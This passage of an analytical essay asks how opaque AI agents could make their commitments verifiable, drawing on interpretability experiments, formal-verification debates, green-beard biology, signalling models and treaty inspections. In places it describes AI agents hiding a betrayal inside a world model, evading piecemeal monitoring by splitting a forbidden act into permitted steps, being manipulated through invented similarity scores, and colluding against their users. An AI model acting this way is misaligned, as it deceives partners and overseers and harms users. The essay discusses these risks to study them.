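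One of Kundu's tests comes closer to checking a model's goals. Kundu trained pairs of models based on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model. In each pair, one model was honest and the other was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Claude could run calculations on each model's roughly 100 million weights but could not run the models. It picked out the sycophantic model in all six runs. In the earlier study that Kundu was repeating, GPT-6 Astra had failed at this in all four attempts. Claude's task was still much easier than inspecting a trading partner, because Claude had two models to compare and knew which difference to look for.

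Today's leading agents are far larger than the networks in the other tests. A network of 20 billion weights is about 1.5 million times the size of Kundu's Atari players. Printed in the same compact format, it would fill more than 50 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Crayton cautions that the study does not show the results would hold even at a million weights. The Gemma test suggests that calculation tools can partly overcome this problem. If AI systems keep getting better at reading networks, they will be able to understand some that are now opaque to them, and there will be less to gain from redesigning those networks.

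### The dispute between Dickson and Omohundro

A proof about a network covers only a mathematical object. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this makes proofs a poor defence against dangerous AI. One of Dickson's examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had used formal verification to show that internal bugs would not make the landing software fail. Nobody had proved that the rover would land safely, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission.

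To prove that an AI system will do no harm, verifiers would need an accurate model of everything it might affect, including human bodies and minds. Dickson noted that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Dickson also raised a version of the "trusting trust" problem, in which a proof may not describe the system that is actually running, and thought that only physical inspection of the machines could show that it does.

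Dickson's targets included joint proposals by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who replied in the comments on LessWrong. Omohundro argued mainly that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. The same answer applies to Rice's theorem. On the physical world, he pointed to bridges, which engineers build with confidence from models whose limits they know. A computer could check that a new design follows the engineers' rules, so nobody would have to trust the designer.

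Another participant objected that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that meets every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and called for proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attackers. Omohundro also proposed tying a proof to a particular machine by using hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering.

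Omohundro also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and it has. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving but thought the harder problem was modeling the world and defining harm, which faster proofs do not solve.

Omohundro and Tegmark disagree less about trained networks than it first appears. One commenter asked Omohundro whether anyone could prove that a brain-like system would always act safely. Omohundro replied that the aim was to build software, hardware and other infrastructure that hostile AI could not break. He said that detecting "bad thoughts" in huge neural networks might become possible someday but was not the place to start. For new designs, his plan resembles Tegmark's vericoding, with untrusted AI supplying the proofs.

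Omohundro was therefore defending proofs about how systems behave when they are designed to be provable, while Dickson was mainly disputing guarantees about the effects AI systems will have in the world. Neither offered a way to prove what a trained network will pursue. Omohundro's plan mostly strengthens delegates, contracts and secure hardware, which reduces the pressure on agents to adopt designs that others can verify.

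### What an opaque agent can show today

An opaque agent can still give a partner considerable evidence. It can send a verified delegate or show that it lacks the tools to cheat. With trusted hardware, it can also show that it is running the same weights someone tested earlier. The test results support a limited statistical claim. If the agent kept its word in all of *n* randomly chosen deals, the partner can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than about 3/*n* of such deals.

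The number of tests needed depends on the stakes. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who cooperates gets 2 points if the agent keeps the deal and −1 if it cheats, so dealing is better than staying away as long as the chance of cheating is below two thirds. A handful of tests without cheating would be enough to show that. If the partner would instead lose 10,000 points when the agent cheats, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 5,000, and showing that would take about 15,000 tests without cheating. The agent must also be unable to tell the tests from real deals. Testers can meet these conditions for ordinary purchases, but they cannot stage 15,000 realistic mergers.

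Suitable tests can also show what an agent knows. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose between bets on how often an action will succeed in a series of attempts. The point at which an agent switches from one bet to the other reveals its estimate of the success rate. If it always bets optimally on series of up to nine attempts, that estimate must be within 0.05 of the true rate. Lu and colleagues also proved that an imperfect agent of this kind cannot maintain a guaranteed level of performance across goals of every length and complexity. Certificates based on such tests therefore have to cover specific steps. They can assure a partner that the agent is competent at those steps, but not that its intentions are good.

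### What a separable goal would have to add

Dai's argument that AIs could merge depends on each having a separable goal, which suggests a design with three parts. A world model predicts the outcome of each possible action, a scoring rule rates the predicted outcomes, and a short program takes the action with the highest score. Proving that the short program works would be routine, but a partner would learn very little from that proof alone.

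The partner would also need a proof that the agent's inputs can affect its actions only through the scoring rule. Otherwise, a network elsewhere in the system could make the real decisions while the rule had no effect. A further proof would have to show that the agent cannot replace the rule after the deal. Both proofs concern how ordinary code behaves, and existing verification methods are suited to them if the builders keep that code small.

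The scoring rule has to be readable too. If it is another trained network, the partner must again guess what that network scores highly. A written rule such as "give the partner half of the profits" avoids this, but some part of the system still has to recognise the partner and the profits. If that part is a trained network, it may have learned to detect something else that coincided with profits in the training data, like the mouse that looks for yellow things. Dickson's objection then applies again, because the proof covers the words in the rule but not what they refer to in the world.

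The partner would have to examine the world model as well, since the medical example showed that two agents with the same goal can make opposite choices. The world model would probably be the largest part of the system and the hardest to interpret. An agent could even hide a betrayal in it. If the world model wrongly predicted that taking all the resources would benefit both sides, the agent would take them while still following a fair scoring rule.

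Predictions are easier to check than goals, because events eventually confirm or refute them. Two agents planning a merger could spend a year comparing the successor's forecasts with what happens before handing anything over. This would not test its forecasts about actions it could take only once it controlled everything. It is also unknown how much would be lost by choosing such a design for its legibility, because the most capable agents of 2026 are not built this way.

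## Green-beard genes, similarity scores and the problem of fakes

An agent that cannot prove what it will pursue can still show a sign that usually goes with cooperation, such as a certificate or a resemblance to its partner. The risk is that a *mimic* will show the sign without being a cooperator. Since the 1960s, biologists and economists have studied when such signs stay reliable. Their results matter for legibility because, when mimics can copy a sign, agents benefit from showing it whether or not anyone can tell what they will do.

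### Genes that recognise copies of themselves

A gene that makes an animal have fewer offspring in order to help others should die out, unless the help goes mainly to others that carry the same gene, as relatives often do. The biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out in 1964 that a gene could also help copies of itself in strangers if it gave its bearer a visible label, let the bearer recognise that label in others, and made the bearer help those that have it. Richard Dawkins later imagined the label as a green beard, and biologists now call such genes *green-beard genes*.

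Biologists long thought green-beard genes improbable. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) gives two reasons: one gene would have to produce both the label and the right kind of help, and "falsebeards", which show the label without helping, could easily invade. Hamilton suspected that it would take "something like a supergene", a group of genes that parents pass on as a block.

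Fire ants have a green-beard gene. Keller and Ross (1998), in *Selfish genes*, studied colonies with several queens in the US state of Georgia. The gene, *Gp-9*, comes in two versions, B and b, and every egg-laying queen in these colonies has one of each. Queens with two copies of b die young. To see what happens to queens with two copies of B (BB queens), Keller and Ross removed young queens from their colonies, let them begin to mature, and put them back. Workers attacked 61% of the BB queens aged 7 to 10 days and 91% of those aged 11 to 14 days, but none of the 618 queens that carried b. Uninterrupted attacks killed the queen within 15 minutes.

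Most of the attackers carried b themselves. In one comparison, 82.5% did, compared with 59.3% of workers in the population. Workers with b were no more common than expected among those that attacked ants of another species, so they were not simply more aggressive.

The workers seem to judge queens by smell. Keller and Ross rubbed workers against queens and then returned the workers to their nestmates, who killed four of the ten that had touched BB queens and none of the ten that had touched Bb queens. The ants therefore respond to an odour that can rub off, not to the gene itself. Keller and Ross did not test whether a BB queen could survive if she carried a Bb queen's odour.

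In nature, an ant that inherits the odour almost always inherits the aggression too, because the genes for both are linked. *Has gene expression neofunctionalization in the fire ant antennae* (Dang, Cohanim and colleagues, 2019) describes a supergene of about 600 genes whose two versions rarely exchange parts.

This green beard spreads because its bearers kill queens that lack it, not because it makes better ants. A queen with two copies dies early. An AI standard could spread in a similar way if agents that carried it refused to deal with any that didn't, including agents that would have kept their word. A trait's success also doesn't show that recognition caused it. In the same kind of colony, Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta*, found the b version of the supergene in more than 83% of fertile males,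 where ordinary inheritance would give half. But they saw no sign that workers selectively killed males without it.

### A mimic made in the laboratory

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until food runs out. The cells then gather into a small structure. About 80% become spores, and the other 20% die forming a stalk that helps the spores spread. A strain gains if the other strains in the structure supply most of the cells that die.

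Two neighbouring genes control which cells cooperate with each other. *tgrC1* makes a signal on the cell's surface, and *tgrB1* makes the receptor that detects it. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) altered the receptor so that it was always active. The altered cells gathered in the parts that form the stalk, and the normal cells mixed with them produced 24% more spores than they did on their own.

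The researchers then made a mimic by disabling the receptor and leaving the signal in place. In an equal mixture with normal cells, the mimics mostly stayed out of the stalk. They produced more than seven times as many spores as they did alone, while the normal cells' output fell by 24%. The mimics could exploit only cells with a matching version of the signal, and a strain that lacked both the signal and the receptor did not cheat.

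But in a population of only mimics, with no victims to exploit, fewer than 3% of cells became spores, because the cells also need the receptor to develop normally. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues think this removes such mutants in nature, since a successful mimic ends up surrounded by other mimics. AI agents would be similarly protected against mimics if losing the disposition to keep deals also ruined an agent's other abilities. Nobody has shown that trained networks work this way, and developers can often change how a model treats people without much damage to its skills.

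Fission yeast has a simpler form of protection against fakes. The gene that Wu and Han studied, *gsf2*, makes cells stick together in clumps that shield them from acid. Carriers grow more slowly than other cells in ordinary conditions, and cells without the gene can cling to the clumps and reduce the carriers' growth. Even so, in a mixture that began with equal numbers, carriers made up more than 80% of the cells in the clumps after 36 hours. When non-carriers began at about 1% of the population, their share fell further under acid stress. Sticking is both the label and the help, so a cell cannot show the label without helping. A program that holds both sides' deposits has the same advantage, because the partner checks the same program that enforces the deal.

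### How much faking has to cost

Using the usual payoffs, we can calculate how much protection a label needs. Suppose a share *x* of agents carry a label, cooperate with others that carry it, and defect against everyone else. Honest bearers lose nothing by carrying the label and earn 2*x* on average. The first mimic carries the label but defects against everyone, so it earns 3 from each bearer and nothing from the rest. If faking the label loses it *f* per encounter, its average payoff is 3*x* − *f*. The mimic does worse than the honest bearers only if *f* is greater than *x*.

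While 5% of agents carry the label, faking is deterred if it takes 0.1 points of effort. Once every agent carries it, faking has to take more than 1 point, so a sign that was reliable among its first users can fail when it becomes the standard. Software makes this worse, because a forger may need to break a certificate only once and can then copy the result into every agent it runs. A forgery that takes 10,000 points of effort takes only 0.01 points per deal if it is used in a million deals.

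### The secret handshake and its imitators

A signal that takes no effort to send can nevertheless get cooperation started. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) considers a population stuck in a poor but stable arrangement, and a mutant with a "secret handshake", a signal that the others ignore. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mutant cooperates with others that give the handshake and defects against everyone else. Like DupocBots among defectors, these mutants gain from one another and lose nothing to the rest, so the handshake can spread from a tiny share of the population.

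The improvement lasts in games where players only need to settle on the better of two stable arrangements, because someone who copies the handshake and then acts differently gains nothing. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a mimic that gives the handshake and defects gets 3, so Robson concluded that cooperation can appear "temporarily but not permanently". In the programming tournament that Filan recalled, the string meaning "I will cooperate with you" was a handshake of this kind.

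Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens next in a model where sending the signal reduces a player's payoff. Mimics replace the cooperators, so the old handshake no longer identifies anyone who will cooperate. A new group with a different handshake can then invade the defectors, until mimics copy that one too. As mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In the published version of 2001, they claim only that it cooperates a positive fraction of the time. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods, and it generally did better when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and a lone defector gained little.

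The signal and receptor genes that slime moulds use to recognise one another vary greatly between wild strains, and *Hypermutable hotspot enables the rapid evolution of self/non-self recognition genes in Dictyostelium* (2025) describes how quickly new versions evolve. *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* (2017) argues that this variety helps cells distinguish suitable partners from mimics, or falsebeards. The variety limits how many cells any one mimic can exploit, but it also prevents cooperation between genuine cooperators with different versions, much as incompatible formats would prevent AI agents from reading one another.

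None of this makes an agent's workings easier to understand. A market that keeps replacing compromised badges would reward agents for getting the newest badge early, and an opaque network could do that just as well as a readable one.

### Paying to inspect a partner

The economist Robert Frank considered blushing, a sign that people cannot produce or suppress at will. A blush can embarrass people by giving away a lie, but people known to blush can get deals that depend on trust. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) models people's tastes as developing according to how well those tastes solve such problems of trust. A conscience then works as a commitment device, because it holds people to promises they will later want to break.

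In Frank's model, honest agents can pay to find out whether a partner is honest. Suppose they always cooperate with whoever they deal with, mimics always defect, and the honest share of the population is *h*. With the usual payoffs, an honest agent that deals without looking earns 2*h* − (1 − *h*), or 3*h* − 1. If it pays *k* points for inspection and so finds an honest partner, it earns 2 − *k*. Inspection is worthwhile while

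*h* < 1 − *k*/3.

At *k* = 0.5, the limit is an honest share of five sixths. Below that, honest agents inspect and earn 1.5, while mimics can pair only with each other and earn 0, so honesty spreads. Above it, honest agents stop inspecting, and mimics spread because they earn 3*h*, one point more than honest agents. The population therefore stays near the limit, with about one mimic in every six agents. More generally, the mimics' share settles near *k*/3, which is about 3% at *k* = 0.1 and half at *k* = 1.5. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching summary of Frank's theory, likewise says that the harder it is to detect character, the more defectors a society has.

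Mimics persist in this model, even though inspection never fails, because honest agents stop inspecting when nearly everyone is trustworthy. In the same way, unconditional cooperators can displace the code-reading programs that keep defectors out.

The calculation generously assumes that inspection is error-free, that agents know the current value of *h* and respond to it quickly, that being open to inspection costs nothing, and that one fee secures an honest partner however rare honest agents are. If an agent has to pay for each candidate it inspects, it inspects 1/*h* candidates on average and pays *k*/*h*. At *k* = 0.5, inspection then beats dealing blindly only if fewer than about 79% of agents are honest. It beats staying out of the market only if more than 25% are, so the start-up problem returns.

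Inspection, unlike a handshake, can reward legible design, because part of *k* depends on how the agent is built. If reading an honest agent takes 0.1 points and reading its competitors takes 0.5, a partner saves 0.4 by choosing the honest agent, which can ask for a share of the saving. A mimic would prefer inspection to take so many points that nobody tries it. Partners should therefore distrust agents that are hard to read, which gives honest agents another reason to be readable. But inspection has to reveal what the agent will do, and no available method can read the goals of a large trained network well enough to show that.

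Some people doubt that even humans have reliable signs of character. The game theorist Binmore (2006) counted the idea among old arguments he had thought were laid to rest, and named a later book of Frank's as one of its revivals. The case is even weaker for AI, because a developer can train a model not to show any outward sign of dishonesty that partners have learned to look for, whereas people do not choose whether they blush.

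### Language models told that they are alike

Two copies of the same system can recognise each other by comparing files, as CliqueBot does, but many agents will meet partners that are only similar. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similarity score is enough to make language models cooperate. They gave nine models a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told each how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They asked for ten answers at each score. In this version, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.

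When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o nearly always defected. With a score, they differed widely:

| Models | Response as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Move from full defection at 0% to full cooperation, which they reach at scores of 60 to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% cooperation when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
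| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Chooses more or less at random at every score |

The models that responded were mostly trying to maximise their own points. A judge model found this aim throughout their reasoning, and hardly any concern for the joint total. At high similarity scores, they more often argued that a similar partner would probably reach the same conclusion they did, so choosing to cooperate made it more likely that the partner would too. Philosophers call this *evidential* reasoning. *Causal* reasoning, which GPT-5.4 mini tended to follow, counts only what a choice brings about. Neither player's choice affects the other's, so causal reasoning leads to defection at any score.

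Kundu and colleagues turned the evidential argument into an equilibrium condition. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers switching. That player assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability *b*, the similarity between them, and will otherwise keep the original strategy. The strategy is stable if no switch looks profitable on that assumption. When *b* = 0, a stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, and when *b* = 1, it is whatever strategy is best for two exact copies.

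For the payoffs used in earlier sections, start with both players cooperating and earning 2. A player that switches to defection expects 0 with probability *b*, because the other defects as well, and 3 otherwise. Cooperation is therefore stable if

3(1 − *b*) ≤ 2, or *b* ≥ 1/3.

If both agents start by defecting, each earns 0. An agent that switches to cooperation gets 2 with probability *b* and −1 otherwise, or 3*b* − 1 on average, so defection stops being stable once *b* is above one third. This agrees with the earlier result that conditional cooperation is worthwhile when a partner reads an agent correctly more than two thirds of the time, because a partner that copies the agent's choice a third of the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match it two thirds of the time.

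With the payoffs in the experiment, the theoretical threshold for cooperation is 50%, and the models followed the theory fairly well. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 and then to 10, the threshold fell to 20% and then 10%, and three of the five models they retested cooperated almost fully from scores of 10 to 30% upward. With three players the threshold is still 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Wording also affected cooperation. When Gemma was told how *different* its partner was, it cooperated only if the difference was 0%.

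### Scores that measure nothing relevant

Like a green beard, a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a player will cooperate. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini have a high score, and Gemini cooperates because of it while GPT-5.4 mini ignores it and defects, GPT-5.4 mini gets 3 points and Gemini gets 0. GPT-5.4 mini can act as a mimic without deceiving anyone, because the two models can be alike in almost every respect and differ only in how they respond to their similarity.

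The models did little to check whether a score was relevant. Kundu and colleagues told them that each score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and expert-level exam questions, and the choice of test barely changed how much the models cooperated. Two of the tests compared random die rolls and coin tosses, which have no bearing on how a partner will play, yet Gemini and Claude responded to those scores as well. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

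Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores for five models and had them play one another. Scores based on how often two models gave the same answers to the exam questions were low, and the players averaged 1.02 points, barely more than they would get from mutual defection. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning on the same questions and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and averaged 1.62 points. With the best of these self-judged scores, players achieved 80% of the possible gain, about as much as with contracts in an earlier comparison.

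Overestimating how similar they were thus helped these models, as long as their partners did the same. It would also make them easy to exploit, because an agent that wanted a high score could write explanations in its partner's style. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use invented scores to manipulate deployed agents. They add that similar agents might collude against their users, who would be no better able than before to tell what the agents intend.

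When agents use similarity scores to decide whether to cooperate, developers have a reason to train for the test that produces the scores. If that test is a personality questionnaire, a developer can raise the score without changing how the agent treats its partners or making its network easier to read. To reward legible design, the score would have to be based on something an agent cannot show without having the disposition itself. One example is how the system that will be deployed chooses in test deals it cannot distinguish from real ones.

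## How the English Crown, listed companies and nuclear powers made their promises checkable

Lenders cannot read a king's mind any better than a trading partner can read a large neural network. People have still lent money to kings, bought shares in companies run by strangers, and scrapped missiles because a rival promised to do the same. To win this trust, the kings, companies and rivals usually had to let others inspect some of their affairs or give up some of their power to break their promises.

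### England before and after 1688

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. When the year ended, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that his lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the Crown did not repay the loan until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) lists four such "forced loans" between 1604 and 1625, and the Crown broke the terms of every one.

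A king has a motive to repay his debts so that he can borrow again, and merchants have long relied on reputation in the same way. North and Weingast argue that this motive fails in wartime, when a king who may lose his throne cares little about his credit in ten years' time. In 1672 Charles II, short of money, stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

In 1688 the opponents of James II drove him from the throne in the Glorious Revolution. Parliament offered the crown to William III and Mary II and, over the next few years, took away most of the ways a king could default without its consent. Only Parliament could now raise taxes. It could also veto spending and, for the first time, audit how the government had used the money. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Each new long-term loan came with a tax that Parliament had set aside to pay the interest.

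In 1694 the subscribers to a large new loan became the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans and could not lend to the king without Parliament's consent. If the government had missed its interest payments, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once, and the king would have struggled to draw the rest of the loan.

North and Weingast write that Parliament's "motives were no more lofty than those of the Crown". But Parliament represented wealthy people who stood to lose from a default, and changing the terms of a loan now required its agreement as well as the king's. A lender therefore needed to know only that William could not change the terms alone, whatever he wanted.

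William gave up this power because he wanted money for a war with France, and he got it. Investors took up a third of the Bank's first loan on the first day. North and Weingast's figures show how much the government could borrow after the Revolution, and at what rates:

| Year | Government debt | Interest on a new long-term loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | No long-term loans |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
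| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (in 1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (in 1731) |

The Crown's first long-term loan, in 1693, carried 14% interest. Its debt grew from 2–3% of national income in 1688 to about 40% in 1697.

### Did the new checks make borrowing cheaper?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution. Wars and political instability pushed rates up, and they tended to move with Dutch rates. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms of this kind in the short run. Borrowing had also become cheaper in London before the Revolution. The city government paid about 4% in 1680 with only its reputation as security, although it defaulted three years later.

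Some rulers borrowed cheaply without a parliament to supervise them. In the early 1690s, the English Crown was paying 10% on short-term loans, while France offered 5% and Habsburg Austria 5 to 6% on long-term ones. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, quotes these figures from the historian Stephan Epstein and attributes the difference to control over taxes. Monarchs who had broken their parliaments could raise new taxes whenever they needed to repay a loan, so lenders trusted them. English kings could not, and before 1693 nobody willingly lent to them for long periods.

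Cox still considers the Revolution a turning point. Lenders who distrust a ruler mainly respond by lending less, because a higher interest rate increases what the ruler saves by defaulting. The amount of lending is therefore a better measure of trust than the rate. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, and had £29.6 million by 1715. Cox also separates long-term from short-term loans in Sussman and Yafeh's figures, and finds that the long-term rate fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699.

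The growth in lending is hard to dispute, but the new checks may not have been the only cause. The government needed far more money in wartime, and by 1700 its tax receipts were about three times their average between 1665 and 1685. Some lenders may have trusted the larger income rather than the checks. Cox argues, however, that taxes grew because of the checks, since Parliament granted more once it could control how the king spent the money.

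Cox thinks this control came mainly from time limits. Charles II and James II had received the customs duties for life. William received them for two terms of six months, then for terms of one, four and five years. Allowing for the time before each grant ran out, Parliament could threaten to cut off about 7% of James's revenue and 69% of William's. Cox argues that without this threat, audits would have been wasted effort, because Parliament could have done little about the findings. Similarly, an AI agent gains little by opening its records to a partner that would have to deal with it whatever the records showed.

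The English case also suggests that the pressure to become checkable can be weak. Every Stuart king before 1688 would have gained from better credit, but none gave up his powers to get it. North and Weingast stress that opponents forced the reforms on the Crown, often violently, and that the Crown nearly won. William accepted Parliament's control over new debt only in 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to expire. He gave way because he could not raise the taxes he needed without Parliament.

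### Companies that accept stricter rules

Outside investors who buy a company's shares have to trust whoever controls it. A controlling shareholder might draw an excessive salary or have the company buy goods from a relative at inflated prices. Outside audits make this harder to hide. Some foreign companies go further and list their shares in the United States, where they have to disclose more and answer to American regulators and courts.

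*Why are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?*, by Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, compared foreign companies listed in the US with others from the same countries at the end of 1997. Tobin's *q*, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, was 16.5% higher for companies with a US listing and 37% higher for those on a major US exchange. The difference remained after the economists controlled for several features of the companies and their countries.

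The paper's explanation is that a US listing limits what controlling shareholders can take for themselves, which makes it easier for the company to raise money for growth. Yet fewer than 10% of large foreign companies listed in the US, though this explanation suggests that many more should have wanted to, according to *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed In The U.S. Worth More?* (2002), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper.

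The theory can explain this, because the person who decides may lose even when the company gains. Suppose a shareholder owns 40% of a company worth $100 million, controls it, and also diverts $10 million that they could no longer take after a listing. If the listing raised the company's value by 16.5%, the shareholder's stake would gain $6.6 million, which is less than the $10 million they would lose, so they would reject the listing. If the value rose by 37%, the stake would gain $14.8 million, and listing would be worthwhile. An AI developer would face a similar choice if its agents earned it money in ways that inspection would expose, such as steering customers toward products on which the developer earns a commission.

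Economists disagree about whether the listing causes the premium. Companies choose whether to list, and those that do may already have been worth more. Later research found that the premium disappears after accounting for how highly investors valued each company beforehand. This would mean investors had recognised the better companies without relying on American rules. Even if listing adds value, disclosure may not be the reason, because a listing also brings more shareholders, easier trading and prestige.

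The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave researchers a better test. Congress passed it after frauds at companies such as Enron, whose auditors had approved misleading accounts. The act made executives certify their companies' accounts and required new checks on financial controls. These stricter rules applied to foreign companies on the main US exchanges but not to those with more limited kinds of listing. *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* found that the average premium for companies under the new rules then fell by around 10% relative to the others. An earlier study it discusses also found a decline, mostly among smaller, more profitable and better-governed companies. A later paper by Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz did not find such a decline.

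If the premium did fall, investors seem to have thought the extra checks cost more than they were worth, especially in companies that were already well run. That weakens the case that competition will make AI designs ever more legible. Developers may gain by opening their systems to some inspection but lose by going further, and the most trustworthy may have the least to gain from an additional test.

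A stock exchange listing works as a commitment only while it is hard to leave. Until 2007, foreign companies could take their shares off an American exchange but found it extremely difficult to escape the regulator's reporting rules. When the regulator made leaving easier, some economists asked whether a listing still worked as a commitment.

### Measuring missiles from the outside

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Neither side trusted the other to destroy them unobserved. The United States proposed a comprehensive inspection system in March 1987, and by July the Soviet Union had accepted parts of it in principle, according to a negotiating history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union eliminated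 1,846 missiles and the United States eliminated 846.

The treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS also published, limited what the inspectors could see. They could look at a banned missile from the outside and measure it, but not take it apart. They could enter a building or open a container only if it was large enough to hold something the treaty covered. On ordinary visits, only the host could take photographs, which it did at the inspectors' request, and each side kept a print. The inspectors normally had 24 hours at a site. These limits protected many secrets but still let the inspectors check whether banned missiles were there.

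The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *INF Treaty*, lists five kinds of inspection. On the first visits, inspectors checked the numbers each side had declared. On others, they confirmed that missiles had been destroyed or that sites had closed. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10, and could station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories.

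The Americans watched a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and the Soviets watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, in Utah. Up to 30 inspectors at each gate could weigh and measure every vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Votkinsk was harder to monitor because it assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and had also assembled the banned SS-20. To tell the two missiles apart, the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the missile's second stage without opening the canister. They could also open a canister eight times a year to view the missile inside.

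A history of the US inspection agency, hosted on the FAS site, describes how this system nearly broke down. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the Votkinsk plant, and Soviet officials refused to let CargoScan X-ray it because they had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. The Americans watched the railcar until 9 March, when the Soviets moved it out. The Americans used their right to have the missile's canister opened, but two more missiles left that day without an X-ray. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the machine was running under revised procedures. Being able to open a canister as a second check helped the two sides get through the dispute without ending the treaty.

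Each government paid for its own inspectors' stay. The Soviet inspectors' housing complex in Utah cost $1.6 million and had a swimming pool and a tennis court, according to FAS. At Votkinsk, 30 Americans lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave. The two governments settled procedures through a Special Verification Commission, which had met 26 times by 2001, according to the U.S. State Department. But the main sacrifice was strategic, because each side gave up weapons and let an adversary count what was left.

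### A missile that the inspectors never saw

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in May 2001, but the ban on the missiles remained in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that, according to US intelligence, Russia secretly began developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

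Russia denied this and said the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officers. American officials stayed away, arguing that the display would not settle how far the missile could fly. Russia also objected to American launchers in Romania that it said could fire banned missiles. The commission had met about the dispute in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it, and it could not impose a decision on either side. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

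Nobody knows whether continued inspections would have caught the 9M729. The permanent monitors had watched only one factory on each side, and the visiting teams had mostly gone to sites on an agreed list. Satellites could observe tests but not their purpose. A partner who judges each of an AI agent's actions separately could also miss a violation, because the agent can prepare a forbidden act in steps that are each permitted.

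The two countries have had no such agreement since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, expired. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, saw little agreement on what should replace it. At the end of September there was still no new treaty, and a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. Decades of experience with inspections do not help much when the two sides cannot agree on a treaty.

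### Showing powers instead of motives

In each of these cases, people checked what the other side had done or could no longer do. They chose facts that a suspicious outsider could count or measure, such as tax receipts, company profits and the length of a rocket stage. These checks did not prove good intentions. William III's lenders did not learn whether he was honest, and the Americans at Votkinsk did not learn what Soviet leaders planned to do with their remaining missiles.

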